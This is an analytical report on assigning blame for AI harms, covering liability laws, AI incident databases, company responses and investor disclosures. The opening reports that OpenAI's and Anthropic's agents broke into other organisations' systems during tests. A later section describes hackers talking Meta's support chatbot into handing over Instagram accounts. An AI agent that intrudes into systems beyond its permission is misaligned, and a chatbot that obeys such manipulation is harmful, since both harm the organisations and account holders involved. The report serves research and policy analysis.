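Two larger regulators are also investigating or planning to. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, which had disclosed that their agents broke into other organisations'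 systems during tests.

The FTC is using powers it already has, which may help an administration that opposes strict state laws to argue that the country does not need them. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, and an early case against two famous American companies would show that it is willing to use that power. But whatever their motives, regulators would be neglecting their job if they ignored the companies' admissions. The European Commission's legal position is less certain, because some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and therefore does not cover the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If companies conclude that their own disclosures brought on the investigations, they may disclose less next time.

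### Laws that assign blame in advance

Legislators can also decide, before anyone has been hurt, who will pay for a harm. One advantage is that they do not yet know who the victim will be, but companies already know which side of a future lawsuit they are likely to be on.

| Law | Applies from | Main rule | Who carries the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | January 2026 | Defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Whoever developed, modified or used the AI, if the rest of the claim succeeds |
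| Colorado's law on automated decisions | January 2027 | Fault for discrimination is divided between developers and deployers | Each pays for its own share |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Software is a product, and victims need not prove carelessness | The manufacturer, even if a third party also contributed |

AB 316, a bill by the California legislator Maggy Krell, a former prosecutor, only stops a defendant from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still dispute causation, say that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame another person. The law would therefore not bar OpenAI's defence in *Raine*, which relies on misuse. Instead of arguing that an agent acted by itself, a company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is a different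 legal argument but depends on much the same facts. Nor does the law prevent jurors from shifting blame to victims and users, as mock jurors did in research by Nguyen and colleagues.

Colorado's rule came out of a long dispute between industries. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Technology companies and the governor wanted to weaken it before it took effect, but talks in August 2025 broke down over liability. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, and consumer groups wanted developers to share responsibility with the businesses that used their systems, while technology companies objected to paying for what their customers did. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in 2026.

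The difference matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, with 60% of the fault assigned to the employer and 40% to the developer, and the developer is bankrupt. Under Colorado's usual rule in civil cases, each is liable only for its own share, so the applicant receives $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the employer would have to pay the whole $100,000. That is fairer to an applicant who had no say in choosing the faulty product, but less fair to an employer that bought it in good faith.

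The European directive favours victims more. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, wanted companies to bear the whole burden of proof. Technology trade groups such as DigitalEurope opposed treating software as a product in the same way as physical goods. Developers of free open-source software won an exemption for software they supply outside a business.

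The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but only people can claim, not companies, so the mail-order firm could not use it to recover the cost of its deleted customer records. The Commission had proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove carelessness in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025 after industry groups and some governments opposed it.

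None of these laws would help the families in Minab. People cannot sue the US government in its own courts for injuries caused by its forces' combat activities in wartime, and judges have extended similar protection to its suppliers. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the government and the companies that built the ship's computerised Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims, so no jury considered whether the crew or the system was at fault.

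## How do AI incident databases record who was responsible?

When no court decides who was at fault for a harm involving AI, an entry in an AI incident database may be the longest-lasting public account of it. Researchers and officials count these entries, so it matters which roles the forms include.

### Four public collections

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, launched the AI Incident Database in 2020 with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now maintains the database and asks for donations. Anyone can submit a news story or document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in 2019 as a project of Charlie Pownall, who had written a book on how companies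 can protect their reputations online. Its editors also choose entries by hand.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries funded by their governments, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and group news reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses software from the company Arcola AI to label 1,600 records from the AI Incident Database. The tracker does not collect incidents itself. Coefficient Giving, the main funder of AI safety research, helped pay for one contributor's work on testing the labels.

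Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the first three collections as they stood in September 2026, removed duplicates, and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. The two hand-edited collections supplied 2,872 of these, and the OECD's monitor supplied the other 6,129.

### What the editors may write

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's rules as of October 1. To decide whether to include an event, an editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI system (the but-for test). If a company collects data to train an AI system and leaks it through ordinary carelessness with access controls, the leak does not qualify, because the AI system did not contribute to it.

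Editors apply this test only to the AI and do not check whether tired staff or a missing law would also pass it. By design, every incident therefore has AI among its supposed but-for causes, so the entries cannot be used to estimate how often AI is to blame for harm in general. The databases also leave out harms that AI prevented.

Each record has fields for the alleged developer, deployer, and harmed or nearly harmed parties, and for the systems involved. Editors record what public sources allege and do not judge whether the allegations are true. A case like *Raine* can therefore qualify based on the family's complaint, although OpenAI denies the causal link that the test requires. Editors put "allegedly" or a similar word in such a case's title and keep it if the company settles without admitting anything. They can remove the word once a court or regulator has made a finding.

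This caution is sensible because volunteers and editors cannot demand a company's logs. The guide also warns that naming a system does not imply that it was defective or that its developer broke the law. But someone who turns the fields into a chart of companies can easily leave that warning out.

Atherton and McGregor also forbid editors to guess who developed a system. An editor cannot name a developer just because a fake video looks like the work of a particular company's product, or because a lawyer used an unnamed chatbot and most people use ChatGPT. The editor can instead enter a general class such as "chatbot developers" or name nobody.

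### MIT's causal labels

The MIT tracker gives each incident three causal labels, which the AI Incident Database explains on its site. "Entity" can be AI, human or other; "intent" can be intentional, unintentional or other; and "timing" can be before deployment, after deployment or other.

The first label records which entity is "presented as the main cause" rather than who was to blame. If the police blame a driver and reporters repeat it, the label should match their account. The label also doesn't distinguish a user's fault from a company's, because "human" covers both improper use of a system and a poor choice of training data. In the mail-order firm's case, the employee who skipped the approval, the managers who cut the backups and the vendor's engineers who set the broad permissions would all count as "human". A statistic that humans caused a certain share of incidents therefore doesn't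 help either side in a dispute between a company and its customers.

The timing label has a similar weakness. Nearly all entries are labelled "after deployment", since most harms happen to people using or encountering a finished product. A decision to shorten safety testing may have contributed to the harm, but the label does not show this.

A language model assigns all three labels. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two reviewers labelled ten incidents separately and then agreed on a final set of labels. All eight models tested matched the final causal labels more often than the reviewers had originally matched each other. This is easier than it seems, because each reviewer's original labels would usually do the same. If two reviewers agree on 80% of labels and each gives way on half of the rest, each reviewer's original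 labels match the final set 90% of the time.

Ten incidents is also a very small sample. A model that agreed with the experts on only 74% of incidents would still match them on all ten about once in 20 tries. The model used for labelling in June was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and it labelled incidents involving Anthropic and its competitors. There is no evidence of bias towards Anthropic, but a test this small could not have detected it.

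### One hack, three records

In spring 2026, hackers reportedly took over other people's Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support chatbot to change the email addresses attached to them. The accounts included those of the retailer Sephora and the Obama White House. Meta said it had fixed the problem.

The table compares three records of the hack: the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510*, the coding by Allmendinger and colleagues, and the OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

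| | AI Incident Database | Allmendinger and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the system | Meta, plus two general classes of developer | Meta | No field |
| Who deployed it | Meta, Instagram and hackers | Meta | No field |
| How it describes the cause | Hackers "allegedly" convinced the chatbot | A security vulnerability | "A malfunction in its security logic" |

The hackers count as deployers in the first record because the database's definition includes anyone who "intentionally used the system" in the real world. Allmendinger and colleagues instead follow the EU's AI Act, which defines a deployer as someone who uses a system under their own authority. The hackers had no authority over Meta's chatbot, so only Meta qualifies. The study's coding rules have a separate entry for misuse, where an attacker can be listed as a "third party".

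Each record is correct under its own definition. The broader definition helps researchers find crimes involving AI, and the narrower one makes it clearer who could fix the chatbot. But "deployer" usually suggests an organisation that chose to put a product into use, so a reader who sees Meta and a gang of hackers in the same column could easily think they had similar roles.

Even the date affects how blameworthy Meta looks, because a flaw left unfixed for six weeks would be harder to excuse than one Meta fixed within days. The AI Incident Database uses May 31, which it marks as approximate, while Allmendinger and colleagues date the start of the harm to April 17.

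These definitions can greatly change the totals across many incidents. Suppose a researcher has 100 incidents of four kinds and wants to know how often someone misusing AI counts as its deployer.

| Invented incidents | Number | Misuser is a deployer under the database's definition | Misuser is a deployer under the study's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers trick a company's chatbot | 20 | 20 | 0 |
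| A known fraud ring clones voices for money | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A man makes a fake nude of a former partner | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A company's own system fails | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 30 |

The man who makes the fake image does not appear in the last column because the AI Act does not treat someone using AI in private life as a deployer. A company and a critic could agree on what happened in every incident, but if they define "deployer" differently, the company could say that misusers deployed the AI in 60% of the incidents and the critic could say 30%.

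Deployers are also harder to identify consistently than developers. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code a sample of incidents three times and measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 on who had provided the system, but between 0.66 and 0.84 on who had deployed it.

### No field for understaffing

Neither the AI Incident Database's main form nor the OECD's record of the Meta hack has a field for social conditions as a cause. The OECD record's fields include the industry, the type of harm and the people affected. The AI Incident Database comes a little closer, because its field for systems can include an organisation's workflow. Its editors can also list abstractions such as "Privacy" and "Environmental quality" among the harmed parties, but they cannot list a condition such as understaffing among those responsible.

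Researchers have added further sets of labels to some records. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes one set that analyses the causes of failures by relating a system's goals and methods to technical factors. Two categories in MIT's list of risks come closer to describing social conditions. "Governance failure" covers weak regulation, and "competitive dynamics" covers companies racing to release products. But the tracker allows only one such category per incident, so an incident involving both an insurer's faulty software and the weak regulation that let the insurer use it could be labelled for only one of them.

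Editors can reasonably defend leaving out a field for understaffing. News stories about wrongful arrests usually name the software the police used but seldom mention whether the department was short of detectives, so such a field would invite guesses. But without it, a finding that incidents are rarely attributed to understaffing reflects the design of the form more than the causes of the incidents.

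The forms also lack separate fields for what the user had asked for, who had received warnings, and what precautions were available, which were the facts that mattered most to people in the blame experiments. The description may include some of this, but Atherton and McGregor recommend a length of about 500 characters, or four or five sentences.

### Which incidents get a record

Databases usually record an event only if news coverage or a public document describes it. Atherton and McGregor expect them to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language sources, and to miss harms inside private organisations and in ordinary administration. For example, reporters will probably cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance but may never hear about a wrongly refused benefit claim.

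The OECD's method shows how software can add to this bias. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, until November 2024 the monitor's software searched English-language articles for sentences that linked two named entities, such as a company and its product, to an AI incident. An article that named neither the company nor the product was harder to find. One of the OECD's example sentences, about the Key Largo crash that led to *Benavides v. Tesla*, mentions Tesla, Autopilot and the woman who died, but not the driver, whom the jury later held mostly responsible.

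The people who submit incidents also bias the records. The AI Incident Database's public leaderboard shows that a handful of contributors, above all Daniel Atherton, have submitted a large share of its incidents. Atherton also co-wrote the guide and edited the entry on the Meta hack. Relying on so few people makes the records more consistent, but it also makes the totals depend on what those people search for. If a prolific contributor spends a month reading court filings, the number of recorded incidents involving lawyers will rise.

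Familiar company names probably attract entries too. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* points out that a raw count mixes up three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a famous company's chatbot has 50 million conversations and harms someone in one of every million, and reporters cover 40% of those harms. An obscure rival's chatbot has five million conversations and harms someone in four of every million, and reporters cover 10% of those harms. The famous company will have 20 entries and the rival two, although the rival's product is four times as dangerous per conversation. The ban on guessing developers widens the gap, since a story that mentions only "an AI chatbot" adds to no company's total. The guide warns researchers that a high count is not a measure of culpability. Merging two names for the same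 company can also raise its total without any new incident.

### How aviation records causes

Aviation collects better evidence about causes because it has investigators whose job is to find them. The NTSB can take charge of a flight recorder, examine the wreckage and question the crew, while an editor at the AI Incident Database works mainly from articles and public documents. Analysts can then classify the aviation investigators' findings in more detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes one system for doing this, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves.

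In the mail-order firm's case, the managers' decision to cut the backups would go on the first level and their impossible deadlines on the second. An approval request that pops up all day would go on the third, and the skipped approval on the fourth. The form makes an analyst look beyond the employee, but its original version has no level for causes outside the organisation, such as weak regulation or poverty. Copying it into an AI database would achieve little without investigators to find out what the managers had done.

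Aviation also has a way to learn about mistakes that never make the news. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but that airline had warned only its own pilots.

In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA, which regulates aviation, normally waives any penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days and no crime or accident was involved. NASA has no power to punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. The reports can show that a mistake happens and why, but not how common it is, because they are voluntary and mostly unverified.

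AI has little that resembles the aviation scheme. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. A company that voluntarily discloses more may attract investigations, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after disclosing their agents' break-ins. A waiver like the FAA's would be harder to justify for such companies, because it could excuse months of bad management instead of one pilot's slip, and it would not stop victims from suing. It might work better for individual engineers. California already protects some AI employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers, but that mainly helps people who want to accuse their employer, while the aviation scheme also protects people who want to admit their own mistakes.

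## What patterns of blame do the incident records show?

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began to tag official responses from developers and deployers, hoping that companies would explain their own failures. Few did. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the database as it stood in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Editors had tagged 163 of those reports, spread over 48 incidents, as responses. Only five met the database's own definition, which requires a public, official response from an organisation allegedly responsible, so 97% failed it. (The paper also gives the total as 64 in one place. That must be a slip, because 163 is 3.4% of 4,743, the proportion it reports, and five out of 64 would mean a failure rate of 92%.)

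### What companies say afterwards

The official responses included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly deny what had happened. They promised to learn from it but did not explain what they had learned.

Most of the other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or remarks that journalists and regulators had obtained from companies. Richards and colleagues say these remarks often blamed a third party or the user. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection,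 made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model". Both statements may be true, but they don't explain why the publisher did not check the articles or why the developer advertised such a low error rate. Richards and colleagues do not count how many remarks shifted blame, so "often" is their impression of a small collection.

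Richards and colleagues also find that a company is no more likely to respond when everyone knows who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. With 48 incidents, that gap could easily be chance. The opposite pattern is clearer. Nobody had identified either the developer or the deployer in 9.4% of all incidents, compared with 29% of those with responses. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who were angry about them. One incident, in which students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, accounts for 21 of the 163 tagged reports. Lawmakers there concentrated on punishing whoever makes such images. Richards and colleagues object that the debate largely ignored social media companies, whose anonymous accounts make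 the culprits hard to find.

Their reading of Tesla crashes complicates Elish's account of drivers as moral crumple zones. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, a reporter counted it as the third such collision with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. A driver's inattention can explain one crash, but after several similar crashes people start to look at what the cars have in common. This is a single article, and nobody has counted how often reporters shift their attention from the driver to the car.

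Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked for responses in a much larger collection, 9,705 entries from three databases. They treat denial as a separate category, drawing on a theory of crisis communication that groups it with attacking the accuser and finding a scapegoat. In their view, denial delays the information that regulators and courts need, and can prolong the harm. This is true of false denials, but Audi was mostly right to deny that its cars accelerated by themselves, and regulators who ignored its denial would have looked for the wrong fault. Popchanovska and colleagues do not check whether denials are true, so their category includes both largely accurate denials like Audi's and false ones like the Post Office's.

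They also used only one article per entry. For the AI Incident Database, this was the first article linked to the incident, which will usually predate any independent finding. A language model extracted the responses, and a second model judged 87% of a sample of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source. Most of the unfaithful ones had dropped a hedge or the speaker's name. Such omissions would have little effect on a count of product recalls, but they could turn "the company says the user ignored a warning" into "the user ignored a warning".

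### What counts as attribution

In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) classified what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC Repository. They report that 47% involved "attribution", but they do not define the term as establishing who was responsible.

| Category | What it covers | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Public outcry, and any statement by the accused party, including a denial | 54% |
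| Attribution | Investigations and lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Fines, criminal charges, dismissals and compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Design changes, recalls, withdrawn products, new laws and policies | 28% |

Xiao and colleagues counted Tesla's publication of a car's logs after a crash as acknowledgment, although Tesla published them to suggest that the driver had caused the crash. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies counts as attribution, although no court has decided what caused her son's death. The 47% is therefore the share of incidents that somebody investigated (34%) or sued over (17%), with some overlap.

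AI companies made public statements in 489 of the incidents and paid compensation in 53. Xiao and colleagues conclude that companies are more inclined to manage perceptions than to put things right. This may be so, but settlements can take years longer than statements. The data end in December 2024, so they miss later settlements such as Garcia's with the company in January 2026. Some accused companies also owe nothing, but the paper calls them "perpetrators", which assumes they are at fault.

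GPT-4 Turbo did most of the coding. In a test on 200 incidents, it matched human coders on 87% of actions and on 79% of judgments about who took them. The 13% error rate for actions is large compared with the frequency of a category such as compensation, which appears in only 6% of incidents.

### Are developers to blame for 5% or 74%?

Two other studies appear to reach very different findings about developers. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024 that the AIAAIC Repository labelled as privacy or ethics issues. Two researchers read every report and could assign several causes to each. They found organisational causes in 58% of incidents, human causes in 34%, technical causes in 12%, developers' decisions in 5% and governmental causes in 4%.

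The 5% covers only decisions to build in harmful functions, such as software that undresses people in photographs, so a developer's lawyer who quoted it would understate developers' responsibility. If a developer trains its model on users' data without asking them, the study counts this as an organisational cause. When the researchers recorded who was responsible instead of the type of cause, developers and their partners formed the largest group. The human category also includes the public's lack of trust in AI, so the study counts the more than 56,000 South Korean parents who opposed AI textbooks among the causes of the incident they were complaining about.

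The higher figure comes from De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They surveyed 202 workers and 197 software developers about which of two opposite traits, such as "imaginative" or "practical", an AI system should have for a given task. They then used a language model to judge, from news reports of 214 workplace incidents, whether the system had shown the trait that workers did not want, and whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. In total, 179 incidents (84%) met this but-for test. They attributed a mismatch to developers if the surveyed developers had preferred the unwanted trait. They put this at 74% of the 378 cases in which a mismatched task contributed to an incident, although the 293 cases they list would be 78%.

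The people surveyed did not build the systems in the news reports. The 74% figure shows that developers in general want different things from workers, but not what the makers of a particular product intended. The paper has better evidence for one case, Amazon's automated dismissal of delivery drivers, where it quotes an engineer describing a view inside Amazon that the programme's benefits "far outweigh the collateral damage".

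The 84% is also less striking than it looks. In the most common mismatch, found in 59% of the cases, the system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", and nearly any mistake could be avoided by more precise software. The proportion was highest for legal work, at 97%, mainly because chatbots had invented references. Most of those incidents would also have been avoided if the lawyer had checked the citations, but the study did not test for this.

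In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents, then tested them on 200 incidents chosen at random. Three are intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but in an unsuitable setting. AI error was the most common mechanism.

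Several mechanisms can operate at once. A company that ran English tests for British visa applicants used voice recognition to detect people sitting the test for others. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings. Two staff members had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, and they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann classifies this case under human oversight, but the harm required the software's errors, reviewers who deferred to them, a company that did not find the 97% rate suspicious, and a government that relied on the results. Crashes involving driver assistance appear under both AI error and human oversight. Hoffmann notes that in the second group, federal investigators found many cases in which the system had handed control to the driver less than a second before impact.

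Outsiders often lack the facts to choose between these labels. They usually cannot tell which model an app contains, so they do not know whether somebody misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm. They also cannot see what managers discussed. Where intent is unclear, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional. That is a fair default, but it favors companies even when they hold the records that could show intent.

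### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must describe their main risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and can be held liable if they mislead investors. Allmendinger and colleagues used these filings to find out which AI harms companies had warned about. They took the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident, and sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk.

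| Number of incidents | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed at the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at the next filing | 7 | 950 |

In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so soon afterwards. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) to the SEC.

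This can happen without deceit, because companies have to disclose only "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and a flaw in its chatbot has a 10% chance of leading to a $10 billion judgment. The expected loss is $1 billion, a tenth of a year's profit, and investors would want to know. Suppose the company also changes its search engine in a way that costs small publishers $10 billion, but none of them can sue and no advertisers leave. The expected cost to the company is zero, so it can leave the risk out without misleading investors.

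Two incidents from November 2024 follow this pattern. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had warned in its filings about the first type of harm but not the second. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, perhaps because the company is so large that few AI failures could noticeably affect its profits. Legal protection may also make companies less likely to disclose fraud risks. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud incidents, many of which involved scammers misusing platforms that the law largely shields from liability.

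Allmendinger and colleagues found that the gap between system failures and social harms was nearly as wide among the 13 companies with incidents of both kinds, so differences in which companies cause which harms do not explain it. Overall, the proportion of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social harms it was still 96% from 2024 on.

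A general sentence about AI making mistakes could count as a match, so a match does not mean that the warning was any good. The study also leaves out companies without SEC filings, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It measures what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them, so some may have hidden risks that investors would have cared about. A company can also mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true.

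Filings can still help settle disputes about blame, because they show which risks a company had foreseen. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly in warnings about accidents involving driver assistance. The company could still blame a driver for a crash, but it could hardly claim that such crashes were unforeseeable. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Eleven weeks later, by the study's dating, hackers began tricking its support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts, though the warning does not show that Meta knew about that particular flaw.

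### Looking for motive

A company that blames a user may be right, so these counts don't measure how often self-interest motivates blame. Better evidence would be a double standard, a reversal of position, a contradiction between private records and public statements, or an independent finding against the speaker.

The databases contain little about double standards, since news reports rarely mention how much evidence a company demanded before accepting a claim. Reversals should be easier to find, because the same companies appear as suppliers in some incidents and as customers in others. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had already disclosed the risk in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. These figures measure warnings rather than blame, and the gap may simply reflect that suppliers know more about their own products. Nobody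 has compared what the same company says about user error as a supplier and as a customer.

Private records rarely reach an incident database unless someone leaks them or a court orders their release. A company's filings to investors are public, and it has a legal reason to be accurate in them, so researchers could check its press statements against what it told investors about the same product.

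Independent findings are the most promising source. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied. If even a quarter of those inquiries led to detailed public findings, researchers would have 55 incidents to work with.

### A test for motivated attribution

A feasible study could then proceed as follows:

1. Choose incidents because an independent body later published its findings, whether or not the findings embarrassed the company.
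2. Collect what each party said before the findings came out, including the developer, the deployer, the user, the victim's lawyers, the police and outside critics.
3. Break the statements into claims that somebody can check, such as "the driver had switched the system off", and remove the speakers' names.
4. Have one group of coders decide which claims would suit each party, and another group compare the claims with the findings.
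5. For each party, record wrong claims and also known causes that it failed to mention.

The last step needs care. The table gives invented results for developers across 55 incidents.

| Invented results | Suits the developer | Hurts the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims developers made | 160 | 40 |
| Of these, wrong | 30 (19%) | 10 (25%) |
| Causes investigators found | 90 | 110 |
| Of these, mentioned by developers | 72 (80%) | 22 (20%) |

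Three quarters of the developers' errors (30 of 40) were in their own favour, because developers made four times as many claims that suited them as claims that didn't. The claims that suited them were wrong slightly less often than the others. A split this uneven would occur about once in 900 tries if each error were equally likely to go either way, but that calculation ignores how many claims of each kind they made. The developers' bias was in what they left out, since they mentioned 80% of the causes that pointed to somebody else and 20% of those that pointed to themselves. Boeing's statement after the Lion Air crash, which discussed maintenance and omitted MCAS, would widen that gap even though it contained no false sentences.

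An omission counts against a speaker only if the speaker could have known about the cause at the time, so coders would have to check the dates of internal warnings and reports. They would also have to analyze statements by plaintiffs' lawyers and critics the same way, since they may leave out just as much. Statements by outside engineers with no stake would provide a baseline for honest error. Even then, the study could not tell whether a speaker was lying, sincerely biased, or following a lawyer's advice to keep quiet.

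Coders should use every cause in an official report, not only the one the investigators call "probable", and should set aside points on which two official inquiries disagree, as they did about the sensor on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The results would apply best to transport and privacy, where regulators often publish findings, and much less well to deaths linked to chatbots, which no public body routinely investigates.

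Nobody seems to have done such a study. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as "nascent". The causal research it cites is meant to reconstruct failures so that others can prevent them, and does not score the parties' accounts. The nearest precedent is Barnes and Bero's comparison of reviews of passive smoking, which linked conclusions to funding but did not check each author's claims against a later inquiry.
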